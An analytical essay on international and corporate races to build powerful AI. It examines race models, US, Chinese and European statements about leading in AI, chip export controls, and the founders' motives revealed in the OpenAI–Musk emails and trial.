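Subversion arises because the two states have such different chances of winning. If both pause, the laggard has only a 10% chance. If it races while the front-runner pauses, its chance rises to 33%, and the front-runner's falls to 67%. So if the two agreed to draw lots at 90/10 odds, the laggard would be the one to break the agreement, even if it knew that its haste could cause the catastrophe.

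If W falls from 1 to 0.7, evenly matched states can sustain a pause once C reaches 0.81, rather than 1.59. More uncertainty about the technology also makes a pause easier to sustain, because cutting corners is then less likely to decide who wins. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments have come to see a loss of control as more costly, and cite expert statements, opinion polls and the founding of national AI safety institutes. This is some evidence that C is rising, but not about W. They also acknowledge that their model treats each country as a single player making one decision, whereas a real government could change course several times and might care more about the next election.

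The other models also take the value of winning as given. Enmity and the gap between A and B could each represent fear of a rival, hope of profit or a wish for glory without changing the equations. None of these models is evidence that any government cares a great deal about winning. Writers on AI races who discuss motives tend to explain them by fear. Katzke and Futerman assume this, and Hendrycks and colleagues write that competition between states arises from the need for security rather than a desire for dominance.

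### "Better dead than Red"

Some parties might prefer a catastrophe to a rival's victory. Armstrong and colleagues mention this possibility, an enmity above 1, but leave it out of their model. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to the other side was worse than risking nuclear war. They warn that similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if they thought the alternative was to fall behind. By contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton said that an acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere in the first atomic test was three in a million. Katzke and Futerman quote his reason, that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

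Officials could accept a double-digit risk of catastrophe even if they think catastrophe is worse than defeat. Suppose a state is sure that its rival will win safely unless it races, and that racing would give it an even chance of winning. It should then race at a 10% risk of catastrophe even if it thinks the gap between defeat and catastrophe is four times the gap between victory and defeat. To refuse at Compton's figure of three in a million, it would have to think the first gap is about 170,000 times the second.

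Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a state races without hating its rival. Suppose the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that China has a 20% chance of building it if the United States does not. If Americans think Chinese dominance would be as bad as losing control, they will build. Leaving aside any gains from winning, they would hold back only if they thought losing control was more than twice as bad. The decision therefore depends heavily on the 20% estimate, which is a guess about a rival's plans.

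Even a party that prefers catastrophe to defeat will usually prefer drawing lots to racing. With even odds, the draw replaces the 15% chance of catastrophe with an extra 7.5% chance of winning and an extra 7.5% chance of losing. The party gains from this as long as it prefers its own victory to catastrophe more strongly than it prefers catastrophe to the rival's victory, which Armstrong and colleagues would describe as an enmity below 2. But if the party loses the draw, it faces the one outcome it considers worse than catastrophe. It could agree to the draw in good faith and, after losing, have reason to wreck the winner's AI even if that put everyone in danger.

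## What governments say and do about leading in AI

Race models can't show how much governments want to win, so the obvious evidence is what governments say about AI. Most say they want to lead, but "lead" can refer to at least four different goals, and a share in a jointly controlled AI would satisfy only some of them.

### Four things a government could mean

A government may just want more capability and call it leadership because that sounds better in a speech. It may want to be ahead because it fears what a rival would do with a lead. It may want to be ahead for its own sake, which is a positional preference. Or it may want to stop a rival from leading, and not mind if nobody leads. Different wording and conduct would point to each:

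| What the government wants | Wording that would point to it | Conduct that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| More capability | Goals it could reach whatever others do, such as better hospitals | Selling chips to a rival if the profits pay for more research at home |
| A lead for security | A named danger, and some idea of how big a lead is enough | Giving up part of the lead in return for reliable protection |
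| A lead for itself | Talk of greatness, with no use for the lead | Paying to stay ahead after the danger has passed |
| No lead for the rival | Talk of denying, preventing or balancing | Slowing the rival at a cost to itself, but accepting a tie |

A government can want both to lead in AI and to keep its rival from leading, and the second wish usually comes from fear. The most important question for a sharing agreement is whether the government would accept a tie. It would if it only wanted to deny its rival the lead, but not if it wanted the lead for itself. These two kinds of government would be hard to tell apart in everyday policy, because both would build quickly and restrict what the rival could buy.

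### The largest possible lead

In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, called for "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including advanced logic and memory chips (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). These chips are the main components of the computers that train AI. Sullivan said that the United States had previously taken a "sliding scale" approach to export controls, which required it to stay only a couple of generations ahead, and that this approach no longer suited the times.

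The change lets the gap between a rival's chips and the best chips grow with each generation. If each generation is twice as good as the last, a rival under a two-generation sliding scale can always buy chips a quarter as good as the best, because the limit rises as the best chips improve. If the limit stays where it is, the rival's chips are an eighth as good as the best after one more generation and a sixteenth as good after two.

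A government that only wanted to be first would have no reason to keep widening the gap once its lead was safe. Sullivan's phrase therefore fits either a wish to have as much more than the rival as possible, or a fear so great that each extra generation of lead seems to add safety. He gave mostly security reasons, citing new military and intelligence capabilities and a competitor set on overtaking the United States. He also pointed out that restrictions had forced Russia to use dishwasher chips in military equipment, and he thought that denying technology to an adversary through export controls could weaken its forces over time. On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he later summed up the policy as "compete like hell" while managing the competition so that it didn't turn into conflict.

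The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gave three reasons for leading: national security applications, economic growth, and "avoiding strategic surprise". A country doesn't need to be ahead of others to grow, but being at the frontier makes it more likely to see a breakthrough coming. A government that fears surprise therefore has a reason to care about its relative position, even if it doesn't value being ahead for its own sake.

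The memorandum also names "the preeminence of United States technology and innovation" as a measure of success, which is positional wording. But people often measure themselves by rank when they want something else, as a company may track its market share when it wants profit. The other measure of success is American leadership in developing global norms. A country can lead in that way only if others choose to follow, so it has a reason to keep them reasonably content.

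A month later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that advises Congress, went further and recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (The Washington Times, 2024). The comparison suggests fear as the motive, since the Manhattan Project began in case Germany got the bomb first. The precedent fits that motive imperfectly, because the project carried on after Germany surrendered and the original danger had gone, though the war with Japan was still a reason to continue. One of the commissioners defended the proposal by arguing that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power, which is a forecast about payoffs and little evidence of preferences.

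### "Dominance" as a means to other things

The second Trump administration replaced "leadership" with "dominance" in many of its texts. A January 2025 executive order made it policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of national security, the economy and human flourishing. The order presents dominance as a means to these goals, but human flourishing doesn't obviously require it, since a cure for a disease helps American patients just as much if a Chinese laboratory has one too. The order alone doesn't show whether the drafters were using the word loosely or wanted dominance for some other reason.

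The White House had used the word "dominance" before 2025. When President Trump released a strategy for emerging technologies in 2020, the *Statement from the Press Secretary* called "American dominance in science and technology" vital to economic and national security.

In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*. Its website, headed *AI Action Plan*, describes a race "to achieve global dominance" and says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and security benefits. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called winning "non-negotiable" in a White House (2025) release, also citing prosperity and security. Trump's preface, which Computer Weekly quoted, called it a "national security imperative" to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The word "unquestioned"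 seems to add little to security, because a lead that others question can protect a country just as well as one they admit, unless the doubters are tempted to test it. The word makes more sense if part of the aim is recognition.

The plan's comparison of AI with the race to the Moon supports the same conclusion. The Moon landing brought the United States little direct military benefit but great prestige, and coming second would have brought almost no prestige. But the Moon race is also a familiar story of American success, and politicians use it to promote all kinds of programmes.

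The body of the United States federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) calls for "the most powerful AI systems in the world", but also for faster adoption by American hospitals and businesses, which the United States could achieve regardless of what its rivals did. It proposes to export American chips, models and software to every country willing to join "America's AI alliance", so that those countries don't come to depend on a rival's technology. The United States seems to want to lead a large group of countries and to keep China from leading one. If it wanted the widest possible lead over every other country, it would keep its best systems at home.

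The plan calls "denying our foreign adversaries access" to advanced computing power a matter of "both geostrategic competition and national security". Competition seems to be separate from security here, and the plan doesn't explain what the competition is for.

Trump made the most direct statement in September 2026, with the slogan "Whoever wins AI, wins." *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk* (Bolt, 2026) reports that he used it while rejecting fears about the technology. Rendall and colleagues quote the slogan along with his claim that the United States is ahead of China and everyone else and will stay there. A week later, he said the United States would keep racing to become the undisputed global leader, as *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence* (Datoc, 2026) reports.

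Of the American statements, the slogan comes closest to treating the lead as an end in itself, because it gives no further reason to win. It can also be read as a winner-take-all claim that whoever leads in AI will lead in everything else. Slogans are short and leave out reasons, so Trump may still have had some. His rejection of "globalist" control is more relevant to a shared AI, which would need some form of joint control. But a government can reject international control to keep making its own decisions, as a small country with no hope of leading might.

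### No domination, but the best of everything

The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) almost perfectly expresses the wish to deny others a lead. It says that the United States "rejects the ill-fated concept of global domination for itself" and must prevent domination by anyone else. Taken literally, this describes a government that would be satisfied with a tie and should welcome an even split of a shared AI if it trusted the terms.

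The rest of the strategy is harder to reconcile with a tie. Its opening sentence presents strategy as the way to keep America "the world's strongest, richest, most powerful, and most successful country". Its list of overall national goals begins with survival and safety, then adds having the world's best or strongest armed forces, nuclear weapons, economy, industry, energy sector, and science and technology. Some of these rankings have an obvious use. The strategy argues that strength deters attack, and that the United States must therefore develop the most advanced technologies. It's less clear why safety requires the world's most innovative energy sector rather than just an excellent one.

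American officials say in the strategy that they want the world's best of nearly everything, so their wish for the best AI may reflect a habit of writing more than any particular feeling about AI. Elsewhere, though, the strategy lists among the country's vital interests that American technology and standards, particularly in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, "drive the world forward". This is a wish to be first as the supplier and rule-maker for other countries, which would still leave them better off than if they had no AI.

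The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (August 2026) is more restrained about AI than the slogans suggest. It calls for "clear technological superiority" under the sea and in space, but only "competitive advantage" in military AI. It justifies leading in AI mostly as insurance, since nobody knows when artificial general intelligence might arrive or what it would mean for security, and a country that leads is less likely to be caught out by a breakthrough. Biden's 2024 memorandum made the same argument about surprise, although the two presidents disagreed about most other AI policy.

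The same strategy warns against contests that use up resources "without improving U.S. security". Someone who valued the lead for itself wouldn't accept that test, because they would want to win even if winning made nobody safer. The strategy also tells agencies to work out where to compete for advantage, where to deny advantage to adversaries, and where "mutual restraint serves American interests". Its examples of restraint are the bans on biological and chemical weapons and on stationing weapons of mass destruction in space. It doesn't include AI among them, and it rules out halting technological progress as a way to protect against new threats. Still, it gives American officials a way to argue for limits on AI without seeming to give up on leading, if they could show that competing would leave the United States no safer.

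### Why these texts are weak evidence of motive

A strategy's wording depends on its purpose and on whom it needs to persuade. The science and technology strategy, which Congress requires by law, was written to guide federal research spending. The commission was asking Congress to approve and fund a programme. In both cases, "we must lead" is a better argument than "this would be useful", because it makes refusing look like giving up the lead.

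Officials have also cited American leadership to justify opposite policies. In 2024 the Biden administration said that testing AI systems for danger was essential to preserving American leadership. In 2025 the Trump administration said that companies needed freedom from red tape to maintain it. The 2024 memorandum also cited this goal to justify easier visas for foreign experts. If a wish to lead can justify almost any policy, drafters can put it at the top of a document even if nobody feels it strongly.

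When a government talks about dominance in AI, this should only slightly raise our estimate of the chance that it wants to lead for its own sake. Suppose we start with an estimate of 30%, and that governments with this motive would talk about dominance 90% of the time. Governments with other motives might do so 75% of the time, because they face the same voters and need the same budgets. Hearing such talk should then raise our estimate to only about 34%. The percentages are invented, but the estimate will hardly change as long as both kinds of government have nearly the same reasons to talk this way.

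The modest statements deserve the same suspicion. The 2025 strategy rejected global domination in a passage blaming earlier leaders for costly foreign commitments, a complaint popular with many of the president's supporters. Governments also have diplomatic reasons to mislead. They can gain by seeming unwilling to settle for less than first place if they expect to negotiate over AI, or by seeming easily satisfied if they want to calm their rivals.

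The public texts are also incomplete. The 2024 memorandum has a classified annex that covers, among other topics, countering adversaries' use of AI. Records of officials discussing what they would accept and what they feared would be much better evidence than anything they wrote for publication, but historians usually have to wait decades for them.

### China's plans

China's best-known statement about leading in AI is the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, which its cabinet, the State Council, published in 2017. The plan called for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead in some areas by 2025, and reach a world-leading level overall by 2030. It also aimed to build a first-mover advantage, and it described AI as a new focus of international competition that affected national security. Unlike these positional goals, the plan's target of a core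 AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan a year by 2030 did not depend on what other countries did.

China's goal is often translated into English as becoming "the world's primary AI innovation center". The original is less definite, because Chinese has no word for "the" and the adjective can mean either "main" or "major". The phrase could therefore mean that China wants to be first, or that it has the weaker but still ambitious goal of being one of several leading countries.

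More recent Chinese plans focus mostly on using AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 90% of their potential users by 2030, a target that doesn't depend on beating another country. The Communist Party's proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan do call for seizing the "commanding heights", but in the application of AI to industry. This focus would be surprising if Chinese leaders believed that the first country to build superintelligence would control the future.

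In July 2025, three days after the White House published its Action Plan, China published a plan for the global governance of AI. Premier Li Qiang proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI and warned that a few countries and companies might otherwise keep the technology to themselves. The proposal is weak evidence that China does not want to dominate, because a country in second place would be expected to favour sharing whatever its ambitions. Sharing would give it more capability, make it safer from the leader, and narrow the gap between them. Even a country that badly wanted to be first might offer to share while it was behind and lose interest once it was ahead. The proposal would be stronger evidence if China repeated it while in the lead.

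### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, think China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence. At least in public, they write, it isn't obviously talking or acting as if it were trying to get there first, and neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy or technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues suggest that some of these actors probably believe the story and that others may be exaggerating the threat.

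Much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, whose motives are a separate question. Rendall and colleagues compare it to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and a stake in competitive policies overstated foreign threats. Chinese developers often publish the weights of their best models, which lets anyone run them. This is also hard to reconcile with a secret national race.

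People who disagree point to what Chinese companies say. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that artificial general intelligence was certain but only the beginning, and that the eventual goal was a superintelligence that could improve itself. Alibaba was already spending 380 billion yuan over three years on AI and cloud computing. A few days later, Jared Perlo of NBC News reported that such talk was starting to attract attention in the United States. Chinese officials have also shown small signs of caution. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they feared the researchers might reveal secrets.

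Some of this disagreement comes from treating three claims as one. The 2017 plan shows that the Chinese government wants to be among the leaders in AI, and perhaps the leader. Wu's speech shows that at least one large Chinese company wants to build superintelligence. Neither shows that the Chinese government is trying to build superintelligence first in order to dominate other countries, which is the claim Rendall and colleagues reject. A company can pursue superintelligence for profit or fame without orders from the state, as American companies do.

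However, the evidence that China is not racing is a weaker guide to its preferences than it looks. American export controls have limited China's supply of advanced chips, so China might want to race but be unable to. It might also see no point in announcing a race it expected to lose, since the announcement would only make the leader speed up. And if Chinese leaders doubt that superintelligence is near, they could strongly want to be first in AI and still see no reason to race for superintelligence. Even so, the burden of proof should be on those who say China is racing. The lack of a visible race is what one would expect if there were none, and the arguments for a hidden race could be made about any country.

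Rendall and colleagues worry that the belief that China is racing could be self-fulfilling. If American officials race because they hold it, China may have to respond, even if neither government wanted to be first. This is the security dilemma again, except that one state becomes alarmed before its rival has armed.

### Russia and the European Union

In September 2017, President Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever became the leader in AI would "become the ruler of the world". He then said that nobody should have a monopoly and that Russia, if it led, would share its knowledge as it shares nuclear technology. People who quote the first remark as a sign of ambition usually leave out the second. Russia was well behind in AI then and still is, which gives it good reason to warn against a monopoly. The first remark is therefore at least as consistent with fear of another country's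 dominance as with ambition.

European leaders sometimes describe AI as a race. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said that the race was far from over and that "global leadership is still up for grabs". The Commission's plans have been more modest. In April 2025 it proposed to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Europe could meet that target and still fall further behind the United States. The main worry in European debates has been dependence on American and Chinese suppliers, and a secure share of AI developed elsewhere might greatly ease that worry.

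### What the chip controls show

A government's actions are better evidence of what it wants than its stated doctrine when those actions require a sacrifice. In October 2022, three weeks after Sullivan's speech, the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. American companies lost customers, and the government accepted the loss. That would have been a strange choice if the government had wanted only more capability for itself, unless chips were so scarce that American buyers could use all those that China didn't get.

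The controls are therefore fairly good evidence that the American government cared about its position relative to China. They don't show why it cared, because a frightened state in Powell's model would turn down the same profitable deals as a government that wanted to be ahead for its own sake.

In July 2025 the Trump administration's Action Plan called denying adversaries advanced computing power a matter of national security. It proposed stricter enforcement of the export controls on chips, including ways to check where chips were located. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, could sell its H200 to approved customers in China, with a quarter of the revenue going to the American government. This loosening of the controls shows that a published plan can be a poor predictor of what a government will do.

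Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening as a sign that the United States hasn't consistently adopted a racing posture. It is evidence that the government doesn't want the largest possible lead, and stronger evidence that it doesn't have a winner-take-all preference, because a government with that preference shouldn't give up any real chance of winning for a share of Nvidia's sales.

But the sale is compatible with a milder wish to be first. A government that wants to stay ahead, and doesn't mind by how much, can make money by selling older chips. Trump excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and the Rubin generation after them from the deal. The H200 is one generation behind Blackwell and two behind Rubin, so the United States had gone back to something like the sliding scale that Sullivan had abandoned.

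Some officials even defended chip sales to China as a way to stay ahead. In July 2025, when the administration allowed sales of a weaker chip, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that the United States should sell China enough to get its developers hooked on American technology. If he was right, selling would slow the growth of a Chinese chip industry and protect the American lead in the long run. Opponents thought the chips would help Chinese developers catch up much sooner than that. Their disagreement about how to keep America ahead doesn't show that either side cared less about doing so.

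It is also difficult to infer what the United States wants from its policy, because different people were in charge in 2022 and 2025, and officials within a single administration want different things. Those who worry about Chinese weapons, those who want exports and those who want to win may each get their way on some decisions. The resulting policy can look moderate even if no one in the government has moderate preferences.

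### The talks of 2026

In September 2026, the month of Trump's slogan, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Voice of America reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included it.

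The talks show that both governments see some outcomes as bad for both of them. That rules out the most extreme rivalry, in which each side welcomes anything that hurts the other. The talks are also a little reassuring about Trump's slogan, since someone who believed that only winning mattered might have refused to discuss limits.

Otherwise, the talks give little evidence of whether either country wants to lead. A channel for incidents helps both countries avoid an accidental war without changing which one is ahead. So does a rule that humans must take part in military decisions, as long as both sides follow it. Two countries that badly want to lead could therefore still agree to both measures.

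A limit on the most powerful systems either country could build would be a harder test of a government's motives, because it would let the country behind catch up. A government that wanted only security could accept such a limit if it could verify the other side's compliance and if being level left it safe, while one that wanted the lead for its own sake would object even if verification were perfect. Trump's joint guardrails could in principle include such a limit, but an American president who had just promised to remain the undisputed leader would find it hard to sign.

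## What AI developers say and do about being first

The people who run AI companies have left better evidence of their motives than governments have. Some of them argued by email about who should control artificial general intelligence (AGI) when they had barely begun to build it, and a lawsuit later made many of those emails public.

### Four reasons to be first

A developer may want to be first because the market rewards the leader, because it believes someone more careless would otherwise get there first, or because it fears that one rival will end up controlling everything. Its founders may also want the prestige of having built the technology, or power over how it develops. Only this desire for prestige or power can amount to wanting first place for its own sake.

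All of these motives lead a company to hire fast and buy every chip it can. They would separate if somebody offered the company a way out of the competition:

| Offer to the developer | Wants profit | Wants safe AI | Fears one rival's total control | Wants prestige or power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival takes over its work and pays it all the profit it expected to make | Accepts | Accepts if the rival is careful | Refuses if the rival could then control everything | Refuses |
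| It helps a careful rival finish first, for nothing | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts only if something limits the rival's control | Refuses |
| All developers share control, with limits on each | Accepts if sharing pays as well as competing | Accepts if the joint project is careful | Accepts | Refuses |

Someone can also want prestige without wanting power, or the reverse. A scientist who wants credit might give an invention away if everyone knows who made it, while someone who wants power may not care who gets the credit. No developer has faced exactly these offers, but several have made or refused similar ones.

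### "Someone other than Google"

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a May 2015 email to Elon Musk from Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator. Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory, the year before. Altman also asked in the email whether Y Combinator should start a Manhattan Project for AI. In December 2015 he, Musk and several others announced OpenAI, a non-profit.

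Musk testified in 2026 that around the time OpenAI was founded, Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI, and "there was no counterbalance" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A counterbalance has to be strong but doesn't have to be first, and by July 2017 OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever was aiming higher. He wrote that OpenAI needed to have the best AI results every year and to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". He thought exclusive access to one start-up's chips would put OpenAI far ahead of the competition. OpenAI (2024) published the email while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit.

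A developer that cares about safety can do little to promote it if it is far behind the leader, so Sutskever's plan may have followed from the original fear. But the plan would also have given OpenAI the kind of lead that its founders had feared Google would get, and anyone who simply wanted to win would have made the same plan.

The fear of DeepMind may also have been partly mistaken. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that DeepMind's founders had spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google refused. The request was partly self-interested, since independence would have given them more power, but OpenAI's founders seem to have had much the same worry as the people they most feared.

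### Who would control OpenAI

By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's founders had decided that they needed billions of dollars and could raise that much only through a for-profit company. They then argued for about six weeks over who would run it. Musk, who was paying for most of the work, wanted to own more than half the shares and be chief executive.

His proposal for the board was more modest than someone with a winner-take-all preference would accept, because he expected to give up his initial control. He would appoint four directors and the other three founders would hold three seats, so he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". But he expected this to change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 people. At 16, his four seats would give him 25% of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level. He also wrote that if everyone else on the board was truly against the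 founders, "we should probably lose".

Under Musk's rules, a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two of his four appointees could have blocked any expansion beyond seven seats and preserved his majority. In a September 2017 email, Sutskever and another founder, Greg Brockman, told Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want such control, but the negotiation had convinced them that it was extremely important to him. They reminded him that he feared Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create an "AGI dictatorship", and said it made no sense to set up a company in which Musk could create one instead.

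Musk was promising to give up control later but would have had the means to keep it, a commitment problem that a binding limit could have solved. Altman testified in 2026 that Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but refused to sign a contract to that effect (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026). Altman was a defendant and had reason to say this, but if it is true, the refusal is better evidence of what Musk wanted than the original demand, because a contract would have denied him nothing he claimed to want.

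Some of Musk's reasons had nothing to do with rank. OpenAI reports that he wanted $80 billion to build a city on Mars. Other reasons are harder to explain as a need for resources. According to Sutskever and Brockman, he said he needed to be chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he also said he hated the job. In January 2018, unhappy with how OpenAI was being run, he told the others that he would not accept a situation "where the perception of my influence and time doesn't match the reality". He may have wanted recognition, or he may equally have wanted to avoid blame for a project he thought was failing.

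The other founders' motives were mixed as well. Sutskever and Brockman told Musk, who was funding the work, that they would give up their shares and personal control and make themselves "easily firable" if he would work with them. They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, since his stated reasons kept changing, and how AGI connected to his political goals. Musk ended the talks the same day. A few weeks later, after Musk had challenged them to raise money on their own, Brockman wrote in his journal that success would show Musk "we can outperform him even at something he's great at".

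In January 2018 Musk warned that OpenAI was heading for certain failure and that Google would make everyone else irrelevant. Brockman replied that it "doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". Reversing the Cold War slogan, he proposed a "better red than dead" outlook, which meant not risking the destruction of the world in a close race. No one else in the correspondence says so plainly that winning isn't worth every risk. But Brockman wrote this under the heading "Moral high ground", which he called OpenAI's biggest tool, and he made it a task to communicate the outlook. He knew it was useful, though he may well have believed it too.

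### What the trial added

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023 and sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying its non-profit mission for money. OpenAI replied that he was suing because he had failed to get control of it. In court in the spring of 2026, each side accused the other of having wanted sole control of AGI and said it had wanted nobody to have it.

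Altman gave the most vivid evidence that Musk wanted power. He recalled that when the founders asked Musk what would happen to his control after his death, Musk said that maybe it should pass to his children. Musk described a more limited ambition, testifying that he had deliberately chosen a non-profit for the public good and that any profit-making arm was supposed to close once AGI was "figured out". Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers was sceptical, and pointed out that Musk was building a company in exactly the same field despite the risks he described.

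The trial also made it harder to rule out profit as a motive. Brockman testified that the mission had always come first for him, but he also revealed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. Altman has no direct stake in OpenAI, but Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers drew attention to OpenAI's dealings with companies in which he does have one, including a chip maker and a fusion energy firm.

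Musk's expert witness, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, told the court that the first company to develop AGI would have a very big and growing advantage. He called the struggle "winner take all" and thought it was a threat to humanity. Wang (2026), in *Musk v. Altman live updates*, notes that Musk's lawyers were paying him $5,000 an hour, though Russell had warned about AI for years without that fee. He was forecasting what the first company would gain, so his testimony isn't evidence of what the companies' leaders want.

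The case ended without a finding about anyone's motives. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury took two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. According to The Decoder (2026), the jurors answered only the questions about the time limit and did not decide the allegations.

The lawyers' use of Brockman's journal shows how a lawsuit can distort the record. Musk's filing quoted Brockman's statement that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk as evidence that Brockman was hiding a plan to do so. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) printed more of the passage, which Brockman wrote after a meeting at which Musk had encouraged him. In this longer extract, the statement reads more like a reason Brockman gave himself for not doing it. But the extract also contains the sentence "the true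 answer is that we want him out". OpenAI, too, selected its extracts and left gaps in them.

The journal is still better evidence than the testimony because Brockman never expected anyone to read it. In another entry, quoted in Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*, he wondered whether he and his colleagues really wanted to be the people who brought Musk "to control of the AGI", but he also noted that Musk was famous, rich and smart. Brockman seems to have been both afraid of Musk's control and tempted by what Musk could bring.

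### A promise to help the competition

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI said it was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for precautions.

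A company that cared only about being first could not sincerely make this promise. But OpenAI gave up little by making it in 2018, when AGI seemed far off and an idealistic mission helped it hire researchers. Nobody outside the company could enforce the promise, and OpenAI kept the right to judge whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to building AGI, leaving the details to "case-by-case agreements".

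In 2023 OpenAI cited the clause and a cap on its investors' returns as evidence that its structure discouraged racing. It abandoned the cap when it restructured in 2025. The company's new principles, published in April 2026 as *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), do not mention stepping aside. Altman wrote that he expected periods in which OpenAI would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further.

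Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, takes this to mean that OpenAI will no longer step aside for a safer project. That goes slightly too far, because OpenAI still had the Charter, including the clause, on its website in June 2026 and has not said that the new document replaces it. But Altman promised in the new principles to be open about when, how and why they change, and he did not explain why they leave out the Charter's best-known commitment. That commitment should carry little weight, because it is unenforceable and OpenAI has stopped mentioning it.

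The two commitments also differ in what a developer would give up. Under the clause, OpenAI would give up its place to a rival. In a joint pause, everyone stops for a while and may restart in the same order, so a developer could accept the pause and still aim to be first.

The clause arguably should already have applied to Anthropic, which several former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been saying since 2024 that extremely powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. OpenAI can reply that it is not behind. The clause applies only when another project is clearly ahead, which is a weakness because the most dangerous races are likely to be close.

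After OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman in November 2023, they approached Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, about replacing him and merging the two companies, Reuters reported. Neither happened. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees, many of whom were about to sell shares, threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to fire him, lost their seats, so the people at OpenAI who had shown the most willingness to give up its independent lead could no longer do so.

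Altman has since described the desire for control as a danger in itself. In April 2026, after an attack on his home, he wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" dynamic that makes people do crazy things. PC Gamer quotes him as saying he meant the "totalizing philosophy of 'being the one to control AGI'". He proposed sharing the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. His diagnosis is fair and perhaps candid, but OpenAI mostly shares the use of its models and still decides what the next model will be and who can use it. A rival afraid of OpenAI's power would want a share of those decisions, which access to the models doesn't provide.

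### Anthropic and a lead for democracies

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in powerful AI by building it quickly and restricting their adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and offer its benefits to every country that supported the coalition. Eventually, even adversaries would find it better to stop competing and accept the same offer. He hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently ahead as they were when the Soviet Union collapsed.

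Amodei's plan offers to share the benefits of AI but keeps the lead for the coalition. It should appeal to a government that wants better medicine and faster growth. It offers nothing to a government that only wants to be first, and one that wants security would have to trust a coalition with overwhelming military power over it. Amodei wants the coalition to lead mostly because he fears what dictatorships would do with the lead, and the Chinese government could see the same danger in his plan.

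In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei argued that export controls on chips could decide whether China would have AI as strong as America's. If China couldn't get enough chips, he wrote, only the United States and its allies would have the most powerful models, at least for a time, and they might be able to make that lead last. He said he didn't want to deny China the medical and economic benefits of AI, only military dominance. His *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) warned that AI companies themselves might also abuse the technology. It also supported a lead on safety grounds, because democracies could use it to build powerful AI more carefully.

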